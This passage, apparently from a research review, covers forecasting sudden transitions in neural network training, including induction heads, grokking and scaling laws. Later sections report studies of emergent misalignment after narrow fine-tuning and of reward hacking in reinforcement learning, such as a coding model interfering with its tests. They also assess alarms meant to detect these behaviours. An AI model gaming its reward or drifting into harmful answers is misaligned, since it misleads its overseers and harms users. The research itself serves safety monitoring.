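F = r m²/2 − m⁴/4 + m⁶/6

At r = 3/16, this function has equally low points at m = 0 and m ≈ ±0.87, and for smaller r the outer points are lower. The barrier between the states has a height of 1/96 at r = 3/16. Noise strong enough to carry the system over it can trigger a jump with little warning, because the recovery time at m = 0 is still only 16/3, or about 5.3. If the noise is weak, the system stays at m = 0 as r continues to fall. The barrier shrinks to about a quarter of that height at r = 0.1, and the recovery time rises toward infinity as r approaches zero,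 just as in the continuous case. A first-order transition therefore produces slowing down if the system stays at m = 0 until r is close to zero.

Attention layers may be able to undergo either first-order or continuous transitions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a single layer learns to copy the preceding token, the first half of an induction circuit. Standard transformers use softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. With softmax, the preferred attention pattern jumps in a first-order transition, at about 300 training sequences in the paper's main example. Linear attention, which omits softmax, goes through a continuous transition and then shifts gradually toward copying. If this carries over to full-sized models, slowing down is a less reliable warning sign in standard transformers than in those with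 linear attention.

Slowing down also doesn't show whether the coming change will be gradual or abrupt, because it depends on r, while the type of transition depends on the sign of the m⁴ term. In *Early warning of critical transitions*, Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that sign from simulated noisy data. Their estimates were better when the records were longer, the noise was stronger and the system was closer to the transition. The same conditions make the system more likely to jump before the observer can estimate the sign.

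Other fields have had mixed results with these signs. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) cites a finding that jumps caused purely by noise are fundamentally unpredictable and show none of the usual signals. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) describes systems that tip because conditions change too fast for them, again without losing stability. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) adds warnings with no transition afterward, and false signals from noise whose properties change over time.

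False signals of this kind are a particular concern in training because the batch noise changes as the parameters move and whenever engineers change the learning rate. A more basic difficulty is that a plateau in the loss is often not a resting state. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, the strength of a pattern grows exponentially throughout the plateau. In such cases it makes more sense to measure the growing pattern than to look for slow recovery.

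### Regular averages and random dates

If noise has to push a network over a barrier, theory may predict the average waiting time well but the wait in any one run poorly. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied this in a linear network with 170 parameters and two patterns to learn. From random weights, the network learned both patterns in about 10 epochs. When they started it instead from a checkpoint trained under stronger weight decay, which had kept only one pattern, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other.

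Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate tenfold and plotted the logarithm of the escape time against batch size divided by learning rate, a ratio inversely proportional to the effective temperature. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.991), as the Arrhenius law requires. This supports the law much more clearly than Lakkapragada's grokking experiment did, although Ersoy and Wiesner had deliberately put their networks into the trap.

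The slope of the line implied a barrier of about 0.15, but the lowest pass Ersoy and Wiesner could calculate from the loss was only 0.003 high. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the parameters can move. A forecast of the waiting time based on the calculated height would have been badly wrong, and they got the right barrier only by measuring escapes.

Even with the right barrier, the time of a single escape remains uncertain. In the simplest theory, an escape is equally likely at every moment, however long the network has already been stuck. If the average wait is 5,500 epochs, one run in ten escapes within about 580 epochs and one in ten takes more than 12,600.

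### Forecasts from the recipe and from early training

For induction heads, the training recipe alone gives a rough date. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with many combinations of batch size B (sequences per step) and context size C (tokens per sequence). They fitted the number of steps U before induction heads begin to form:

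U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, this gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size reduces steps by 23%, but each step uses twice as many tokens, so total tokens rise by 55%. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Repeating six of the recipes with two more seeds gave similar timings.

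The data also determined whether induction heads formed at all. In artificial text where 10% of tokens repeated an earlier one, the heads formed when the same token followed both occurrences at least 30% of the time, but not when this happened only 10% or 20% of the time.

A formula can fit well over such a wide range and still be wrong about an individual run. For Pythia's recipe, with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts induction at about step 390, but Howe found almost no induction in Pythia at step 512 and strong induction at step 1,000. The formula also predicts the same step for every seed, so it cannot explain why induction appears earlier in one run than in another.

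An earlier study, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), used the first 400 steps of training instead. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on modular arithmetic, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during those steps and compared this with accuracy on new examples at step 10,000. The settings that produced the oscillations were broadly the ones that led to grokking. One network took about 7,000 steps to generalize, so a reliable signal at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps ahead.

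This method predicts whether a network will grok, but not when. Notsawo and colleagues did not measure how often it wrongly predicts grokking. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the outcome, so the oscillations may partly reflect settings the engineer already knows. Later, Tian and colleagues found sudden spikes in the training loss of networks that never grokked.

### How to judge a warning

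To score a forecast, a researcher first has to define the event by a fixed threshold, so that its date cannot depend on what happens afterward. Howe originally used half of each run's maximum score, until an outlier late in one Pythia run moved the supposed date of the event.

The score should include lead time as well as accuracy, because a rule that only detects events as they happen can still rank the runs perfectly. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports lead times for an alarm meant to catch harmful behavior that appears during fine-tuning. Of 24 alarms, four came before the event, 16 at the same checkpoint and four after it. The median lead was zero, so the alarm was detecting the behavior rather than forecasting it.

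False alarms matter more when the event is rare. Suppose engineers monitor 100 possible abilities, one of which will appear, with an alarm that never misses and has a false alarm rate of 5%. They should expect one correct alarm and about five false ones.

It is better to measure the false alarm rate on runs in which the ability cannot form, for example because engineers removed the data it depends on. If they only stopped a run too early, an alarm in that run may have been correct. Some of the blocked runs should also contain the warning sign for an unrelated reason, since otherwise the test is too easy.

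A forecast should also give a range of dates and be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of events fall inside its 90% ranges. But a wide enough range will contain almost every event, so the researcher should check that the range is narrower than the ordinary spread between runs. The researcher should fix the signal, the threshold and the range before starting the test runs, and score those runs only once. Otherwise, they could easily adjust the rule until it fits.

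### Howe's forecasts of induction heads

Howe applied these standards to 45 small transformers trained on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers, trained on text with repeated passages, and differed only in seed. The other 15 could not form the skill, because ten trained on text without repetition and five had only one layer. The warning sign was the previous-token head, which the induction head depends on. Howe counted a warning when a first-layer head gave at least 10% of its attention to the preceding token.

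The 30 runs learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms came in almost the same order as these events (rank correlation 0.977), with a median lead of 975 steps. The rule based on the training loss, with a threshold that Howe had chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps. The model's early, partial success at copying was almost uncorrelated with the timing of the event (−0.03).

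The lead varied only from 825 to 1,125 steps. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and the event fell within that range in all of the other 15. Howe then tried the rule on new recipes without changing it.

| Test | What changed | Events inside the range | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | A wider network and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
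| Second blind test | A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The blocked runs in these tests were fairly easy, because the previous-token head was not useful in them and did not form. Howe therefore designed a third kind of language to try to cause false alarms. In it, the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even without any repetition. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. It had correctly detected the head, but the head no longer indicated that induction would follow.

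To repair the rule, Howe required a previous-token head and some early success at copying to appear at the same check. Howe had chosen this combination before the trap runs began. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and put the ten successful runs in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Early copying had carried no timing information in the first language, but here it helped show what the head was for.

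Howe also looked for changes that would break the fixed 975-step lead, and found that halving either the learning rate or the batch size made it about 2.3 times as long. The ratio of the event's step to the alarm's step stayed roughly constant. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, so the event came at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe's final rule puts the event between 1.11 and 1.36 times that step. For an alarm at step 5,000, that means between steps 5,550 and 6,800, most likely near 5,950. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, all five events fell inside the range the rule predicted.

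The proportional rule is more general but much less precise. The latest date it predicts is 1.23 times the earliest. In the original 30 runs, the slowest took 1.31 times as long as the fastest, so an engineer who already had results from other seeds would gain little from the rule's prediction. The rule is mainly useful for a new recipe, where no such results exist. The number of test runs is also small. Five successes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%. The combined signal raised no false alarms in a total of 33 blocked runs, which still allows a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

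Results from public models support the order of events but not the precise timing. Howe checked seven sets of checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, and the previous-token head never appeared after the ability to copy. In OLMo-2, the head was already present after 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy. But the next checkpoint Howe used was at 21 billion tokens, so the head's lead could have been almost any length within that interval.

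### Failures on grokking

Howe had developed the scoring method on 466 grokking runs, in which networks learned either modular arithmetic or handwritten digit recognition. Most of the forecasting rules failed on these runs. On ordinary digit runs, a rule combining several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalization. The rule stopped working when Howe changed the training method so that the overall size of the weights no longer tracked progress. This change disrupted the measurements that had kept false alarms low.

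On arithmetic tasks, no rule could give useful warning with a false alarm rate of 5% or less. Some blocked networks showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to grok. Thresholds fitted to one kind of task also failed on the other.

The most worrying failure for AI safety was a measurement that did not require knowing the right answers. An alarm for abilities that nobody has thought of would have to be of this general kind, whereas Howe's successful alarm relies on what researchers already knew about how induction heads are built. The measurement at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test with rules fixed in advance, it raised false alarms in new blocked runs, and Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the changes to the training method.

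One repair worked. Howe combined a simple measurement of what the network had learned with a limit on weight size taken from earlier work on why these networks grok. The combination still gave a median lead of 12,400 steps under the changed training method. As with the trap language, understanding the mechanism solved the problem without fitting more data.

### Circuit formation as nucleation

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, offers a theory of why a precursor should give a date at all. Supercooled water freezes once a crystal happens to form that is large enough to keep growing, a process called nucleation. Dong treats a circuit, a group of components that together produce an ability, in the same way. Its parts must all line up at once, and the rate at which this happens is

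J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D

N is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as attention heads not already used for something else, and ν is the rate of attempts. The drive σ(c) depends on the concentration c of relevant training data. K is the number of parts that must line up, and D is the rate at which partly built circuits fall apart. The average wait is roughly 1/J. If D is small, each extra part multiplies the wait by e^β.

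To test this, Dong trained small transformers on parity tasks, where a partly correct solution gets no credit. When three parts were still missing, the wait was about 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. The wait therefore depended mainly on how many parts were missing, though the uncertainty in each figure was large.

Each extra part made the wait at least 11 times as long in the parity tasks, but only about 26% longer in Pythia. This difference makes sense if most parts of a real circuit are useful on their own and form early, as in the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues. Dong's exponential law would then apply only to the last step.

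For induction, the theory predicts a fixed ratio between the times when the previous-token head and the induction head form. Dong estimated this ratio at 1.241 from five Pythia models, fixed that value and applied it to six others. The median error was 5%, and all six predictions were within 25%. In OLMo-1B, from a different family, the ratio was 1.244. Howe's ratio of 1.19 is similar, although the two studies use different thresholds.

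The 5% figure probably overstates how well the method would work during a training run. Dong dates each head by the point where its score passes 0.5. By Howe's measurements, neither score had reached 0.5 in Pythia at step 512, and the induction score was 0.93 at the next checkpoint, step 1,000. Both dates would then have to be interpolated using data from step 1,000, after the induction score had already passed 0.5. Howe also found that all five Pythia models tested learned induction at about the same point, so reusing the date from earlier models might have worked almost as well.

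A variant of Dong's method is closer to a real forecast because it uses one attention score at step 512, before the ability is measurable. Its median error was 12.8% on the same six models.

### A minimum concentration and a hidden deadline

Dong's theory also predicts that an ability will not form if too little of the data supports it. To test this on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text. Induction never formed in 12 runs with at most 26% repeated text, but it formed in four of five runs at 28%. At 20%, it did not form even with batches eight times as large. In another ten runs, Dong raised the share of repeated text above the minimum at a chosen step, and induction formed every time.

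These experiments are good evidence that the data mix controls the transition, but the minimum depends on the setup. It fell to about 17% in a model with 410 million parameters. In Dong's runs from random weights, ordinary text produced no induction in 16,000 steps, whereas Pythia learned induction from ordinary text within its first 1,000 steps. Dong acknowledges that the experiments process far fewer tokens per step than real pretraining.

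The theory is also least accurate near the minimum, where a forecaster would need it most. Dong measured each factor separately and then predicted the outcomes of three new combinations. The errors were 1.3% and 8.4% for the two combinations well above the minimum, and 112% for the one close to it.

A network can also lose the chance to learn an ability. Dong trained the 70-million-parameter model on ordinary text for different lengths of time before adding the repeated passages. With no wait, induction formed about 500 steps after the passages were added. After a wait of 600 or 1,200 steps, it took about 1,110 steps. After a wait of 3,600 steps, it did not form within another 4,400. Throughout the wait, the validation loss fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63, with no sign that the model was losing the chance to learn induction.

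Dong attributes the deadline for learning the ability to attention heads already being used for other functions. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend restored learning in all six networks, while resetting the weights that determine what information they pass on restored it in none. The deadline came later in larger models, and raising the share of repeated text above about 70% could still restore learning after the deadline. So even with a healthy loss curve, a test that finds the ability missing does not show whether a later change in the data could produce it.

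Dong withdrew some results as well. In an early set of tasks, the networks had found a shortcut that needed only two parts, which invalidated the measurements for larger circuits. Dong had also assumed that each free head was equally likely to be taken at any time. Under that assumption, almost no heads would have been free late in training, but on average five still were.

### Random across seeds, predictable within a run

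Dong presents the 5% result as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues, who found that skills appear at random times in models that differ only in seed, but the two findings are compatible. It may be impossible to tell before a run begins which seed will be early, but much of that uncertainty is gone once the previous-token head has formed. In Howe's 30 runs, the events were spread over 1,750 steps, but the time between the alarm and the event varied by only 300 steps.

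This works only if the last stage is fairly regular. Dong measured waiting times over 60 seeds per setting and found that easy tasks took almost the same time in every run. For the hardest tasks, the waits were close to the random pattern of barrier crossing, in which the time already spent waiting barely helps predict the time remaining. If the last stage of induction were like that, with an average lead of 975 steps, 90% of leads would fall between about 50 and 2,900 steps. For an ability whose last stage is this random, a precursor could help estimate the probability that the ability appears in the next thousand steps, but could not usefully predict the step at which it appears. Some runs may never acquire the ability, as in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, so a forecast should include the probability of that outcome.

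Nobody has yet made and scored forecasts for the skills whose timing varied most in the study by Baherwani and colleagues. Dong's six test models were five versions trained on deduplicated data and one larger model, so none was simply a new seed of the same recipe. Howe used new seeds, but only for one skill in two-layer networks.

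## Sudden changes of behavior during fine-tuning

Grokking and the formation of induction heads change what a network can do. Training can also change how a model behaves, which can be dangerous even if the model becomes no more capable. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, while models trained on matched control data did not. Broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data is called emergent misalignment.

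*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to harmless questions, from an older problem, in which fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that an emergently misaligned model's responses to harmful requests hardly changed. Emergent misalignment comes from a change in the weights, whereas the physicists' warning formula in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* (October 2026) concerns tipping points within a single conversation.

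### An adapter with one direction to follow

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect in a much simpler setting. They froze the original model and trained only an adapter, a small addition to its weights. The smallest adapter has rank 1 and changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + c·b aᵀ

where a and b are lists of trainable numbers and c is a fixed scale factor. The adapter measures how far the layer's input points along a, then adds b to the layer's output in proportion. In a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, training adjusts 10,000 numbers and leaves 25 million alone. If the model has only one such adapter, everything it learns has to pass through a single direction b, which researchers can follow step by step.

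Rao and colleagues find sudden turns by comparing where the adapter came from with where it goes next. With v(t) as the list b at step t, they draw one arrow from v(t) back to v(t − 5) and another forward to v(t + 5). On a straight path the arrows point in opposite directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. Random jitter can also bring the value close to 0 when the adapter barely moves, so they leave out very small movements.

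*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) describes work by Turner and colleagues in which models of several families and sizes learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. Turner and colleagues called this change a phase transition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that an order parameter is most convincing when it differs from the result it is meant to explain. The adapter's direction meets this condition because researchers can compute it without reading the model's answers. But a narrow window alone does not show that the change would sharpen with size, as a strict phase transition requires.

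### Finding a change in behavior without naming it first

A turn in the adapter does not reveal how the model's answers have changed. For that, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch adapted a method that physicists use to locate phase transitions when they do not know the right order parameter. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, describe the basic procedure:

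1. Save checkpoints at regular intervals and have each one answer the same prompts many times.
2. Pick a point between two checkpoints. Pool the answers from the L checkpoints before it and, separately, from the L checkpoints after it.
3. Measure the distance between the two pools.
4. Repeat this for every point in the run. A peak in the distance marks a rapid change.

If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the chosen point, their preferred distance is

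D = ½ Σₓ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x))

D is 0 if the two pools are identical and 1 if they share no answers, in which case a single answer is always enough to identify its pool.

Arnold and colleagues first tested this on a change whose position they knew. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, whether a number was larger than 42, and varied the number. D peaked clearly around 42. But when they gave Pythia models a bare number as the whole prompt, D peaked between 2020 and 2021, probably because these models encode numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 onward as two. The method can therefore detect a real change in the output that doesn't matter for behavior.

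They also compared changes in Pythia's weights with changes in its output during pretraining, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The weights in different layers changed rapidly at roughly 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000 steps. With six checkpoints on each side of a given step, the change in output peaked at the start of training and again near step 80,000, when the weights also changed rapidly. With only one checkpoint on each side, it also peaked near steps 20,000 and 40,000. These two peaks came from single odd checkpoints, after which the output returned almost to what it had been.

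Pooling more checkpoints protects against such outliers but delays detection. With six checkpoints on each side, an engineer would have to train for about 6,000 steps past a change before computing D at that point. The method is therefore good for dating a transition afterward but poorly suited to predicting one.

### How much of the change is misalignment?

In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Arnold and Lörch apply this approach to emergent misalignment and add order parameters written in plain language. A second language model labels each answer for one quality, such as alignment with human values or verbosity. They then calculate D again using only the labels. Replacing an answer with a label loses information, so the new distance cannot be larger than the original. The ratio of the new distance to the original is the share of the total change that this quality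 captures.

An invented example shows how to read these shares. Suppose the answers before and after a transition divide as follows:

| Kind of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and long | 80% | 20% |
| Harmless and short | 20% | 40% |
| Harmful and short | 0% | 40% |

The full distance is 0.41. With only the labels "harmless" and "harmful", it is 0.25, so alignment captures 60% of the change. With only "long" and "short", it is 0.36, so length captures 87%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the harmful answers are also short. The shares measure how visible the change is in each quality, but we cannot tell from them whether becoming harmful made the model terse or the two changes merely happened together.

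Answer length caused this kind of confusion in experiments by Rao and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In one series, they trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. The first round produced misalignment, and about 40 safe examples removed most of it. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky training, as if it had become resistant.

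But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again. An order parameter for alignment alone would have shown the apparent resistance but not its cause. Also measuring answer length could have helped identify it.

### When the parameters turn and when behavior changes

Truong reports that Arnold and Lörch found that the model's behavior changed substantially later than the gradient norm peaked. The gradient norm measures how steep the loss is at the current parameters. Truong describes the peak as an early-warning signal, and an engineer can record the norm at every training step.

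The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues suggest a simple reason for such a delay. In gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of the gradient norm, so the norm peaks when the loss is falling fastest. For a single pattern, the peak comes when the network has learned one third of it. If the pattern has strength 1, the network takes another 1.45τ to learn 90% of it, where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. A harmful behavior that becomes visible only once the network has learned most of the new pattern will therefore appear after the peak, even though learning is one continuous process. A reliable peak followed by a regular delay could still help predict the behavior.

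Rao and colleagues found no reliable peak or turn. With a larger adapter of rank 32, the only clear peak in the gradient norm within the first round was near step 200, and they considered it spurious. The norm also spiked near steps 700 and 1,400, when they switched datasets. With the rank-1 adapter, the direction turned sharply near step 200 of the first round, but later rounds showed no similar turn. Instead, the measurement rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was learning from safe or risky answers, so an alarm based on it would probably have gone off during harmless training.

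They also report that the turn near step 200 did not match the rise in misalignment. This comparison is weak because the misalignment scores they cite come from the rank-32 adapter, while the turn occurred in the rank-1 adapter. They also tested behavior at only every 25th checkpoint, which is too seldom to rule out that the turn came shortly before the rise. The absence of a similar turn in later rounds is stronger evidence against using the turn as a warning sign.

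The timing of the behavioral change is uncertain. Rao and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a judge model score them from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that rescoring the same answers with another judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment. The measured time of onset can then change too. A cutoff can also make a gradual decline look sudden, as in the dispute over emergent skills.

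*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that misalignment always jumps separately from the training loss. In most of its experiments, each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. If this logarithmic relationship is general, misalignment can appear quickly only when the loss falls quickly. The loss curve would then contain much of the information that researchers hope to get from internal signals.

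Truong conjectures a formula in which the delay between the gradient peak and the change in behavior grows with the logarithm of a measure of the model's complexity. Truong suggests testing this with a rank-1 adapter, in about one fine-tuning run. That would be enough to check whether the gradient peak comes first, but testing the formula would require models of several sizes.

The gradient peak that Arnold and Lörch reported is the best candidate so far for a signal that comes early enough to act on, but nobody has shown that it works as an alarm on new runs. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* compared the timing of its alarms with that of the event and found a median lead time of zero.

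Advance notice may also matter less in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Each round in Rao and colleagues' experiments lasted about 700 steps, so an engineer could finish the run, test the model and discard it if necessary. An internal signal would be more valuable if it revealed harmful behavior that the test questions miss, but in these studies the researchers judged their signals against behavior they already knew how to test.

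### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning runs can be much longer, and they have their own failure, called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might interfere with the tests that check its program.

The onset is sometimes gradual. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reward hacking emerged gradually, so it dates the onset with 12 pairs of thresholds and reports the range between the earliest and latest dates.

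*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory of the local learning coefficient to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss in the free-energy formula with the regret and counts recorded episodes instead of examples. The regret is the difference between the best achievable average reward and the reward the agent gets. The theory predicts that training will move in stages from simple policies (rules for choosing actions) with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

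This was tested on an agent that searches for cheese on a grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition the regret fell sharply while the estimated learning coefficient rose sharply.

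In the middle stage, the agent pursued something close to the wrong goal: it headed for a corner even though the cheese was often elsewhere. Further training corrected this because going to the cheese earned more reward. Reward hacking is harder to correct because training rewards it. If the reward is flawed, a successful hack lowers the regret as real improvement does, so a rise in the coefficient would not show which had happened. The coefficient also changed at the same time as the regret in this experiment, so it can be used to detect a transition but not to predict one.

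*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the main directions in which training changed a language model's weights. These directions shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the hacking on mathematical problems, which suggests that the shift is part of how hacking develops. But these results do not establish how early an engineer could detect the shift.

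The benchmark for such a forecast is *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which does not use physics. *SimHack* fits a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, tracking only how often the model solves each problem honestly, hacks it or does something else. The simulator then predicted when hacking would reach half of all attempts in a model with 4 billion parameters, under eight training recipes not used to fit it. The typical error in the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five actual runs of each recipe. The simulator needs a detector for the hack and earlier runs on the same set of problems, so it can forecast only kinds of hacking that engineers have already seen.

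## Predictions made for full-scale training runs

A frontier training run costs too much to repeat, so engineers have to choose its settings from experiments on much smaller models. Methods derived from physics can give them a good learning rate, a close estimate of the final loss and the expected shape of the loss curve, but these methods are much less reliable at predicting when a particular ability will appear.

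### Learning rates that carry over

A learning rate that suits a narrow network can be far too high for a wide one. Theorists derived the maximal-update parameterization, which corrects for this by keeping features changing at the same pace at every width. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. A hidden neuron adds up n inputs. If all n weight changes push the sum the same way, it changes by about nη, so η has to fall as 1/n to keep that change the same size. A rate of 0.002 tuned at width 256 becomes 0.002 × 256/8,192 = 0.0000625 at width 8,192.

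Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) point out in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* that the rule does not apply to every layer. The embedding layer only looks up a list of numbers for each token and does not sum over the width, so its learning rate can stay the same when the width changes.

Engineers call this hyperparameter transfer, where a hyperparameter is any setting they choose before training. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used versions of the rule. It also cites signs that commercial developers use similar methods, such as an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4.

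The rule works better than its derivation suggests. The derivation assumes that the contributions of the random starting weights to a neuron's input largely cancel, while those of the weight changes add up. Kosson and colleagues measured both in language models and found that this difference disappears early in training, which can happen when the batch is large compared with the width. From then on, a layer's output changes by about the same proportion as its weights. Wide and narrow networks should therefore need equal proportional weight changes to learn at the same pace, but the 1/n rule makes these changes smaller in the wide network.

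Weight decay can correct this. In the common version of Adam with weight decay γ, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηγ, and the proportional weight change eventually settles at a value that scales with √(ηγ). In the example above, η falls 32-fold, which makes the proportional changes about 5.7 times smaller unless the engineer also raises γ 32-fold. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well when γ was raised this way and poorly when it stayed the same. In their view, the 1/n rule mainly gives wide networks a gentler start, and a stronger warm-up (an initial period of low learning rates) can largely replace the rule.

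Kalra and Barkeshli gave a different explanation. They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between maximal-update and standard scaling, and nearly all the benefit came from the embedding layer. Standard scaling lowers that layer's learning rate along with the rest, which slows learning and makes training unstable. Weight decay made the loss easier to fit with a formula, but when the data grew in proportion to the model, it made the extrapolation less robust to errors in the learning rate.

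*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that learning rates transfer well without weight decay. But those runs lasted only 2,000 steps, too few at the larger width for weight decay to have its full effect. The result is therefore compatible with Kosson and colleagues' finding that weight decay matters later in training.

Increasing a network's depth requires a separate scaling rule. In a transformer with L blocks, each block adds its output to a running total, and engineers multiply that output by L^(−α) to stop the total from growing. *MuCon* (2026) explains why α has to be at least 1/2: at that value, L independent contributions each have variance 1/L, so their sum has variance 1. This is enough for a network with random weights, but experiments on trained transformers favor α = 1. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found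 that the best learning rate stayed the same across depths with a scaling of this kind and shifted with the main alternative. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (Wong, 2026) reports that the same learning rate was best for GPT-2 models with 2 to 128 layers, using the optimizer Muon and a related one.

These rules sometimes fail. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) tested optimizers that adjust whole weight matrices at once. The depth rule worked from 3 to 192 layers, but the infinite-width rule could be inaccurate at realistic widths, so the best learning rate drifted. Engineers can trust these rules within the tested range. Beyond that range, it is hard to know when the rules will stop working, because researchers disagree about why they work.

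### The final loss

Scaling laws predict the loss itself. A common form is

L(t, p) = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where t is the number of training tokens and p the number of parameters, both in suitably chosen units. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. Engineers fit L₀, μ and ν to small runs and extrapolate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that such relationships have held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but it warns that they are regularities found by experiment and could break down at larger scales.

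Most published fits use runs that had already finished. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes an exception. The Marin team publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters. The actual loss was lower, so the forecast was too high.

Theorists can derive power laws in solvable models, such as a very wide network with fixed features, which learns more of the target's independent patterns as it gets more data. Suppose the kth pattern contributes k^(−(a+1)) to the loss. After the network has learned the first n patterns, the rest contribute about n^(−a)/a, a power law in n. Simon and colleagues list this mechanism among several candidate explanations, along with the dimensionality of the data and the way networks pack many features into few neurons. They conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents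 for realistic networks. The forecasts therefore rest on curve-fitting, and theory explains only why a power law is a reasonable curve to fit.

### One curve for models of every size

The same formula makes a prediction about the whole course of training. The computation for a run is proportional to tp. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), so in the best runs the two reducible parts of the loss always have the same ratio, r = ν/μ. Now measure progress by the fraction x of the run completed, subtract L₀ from the loss, and divide by the value at the end. The result is

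ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The formula no longer contains the number of parameters, so models of every size should follow the same curve. If μ and ν are both 0.3, for example, the reducible loss halfway through the run is 12% above its final value for any model size.

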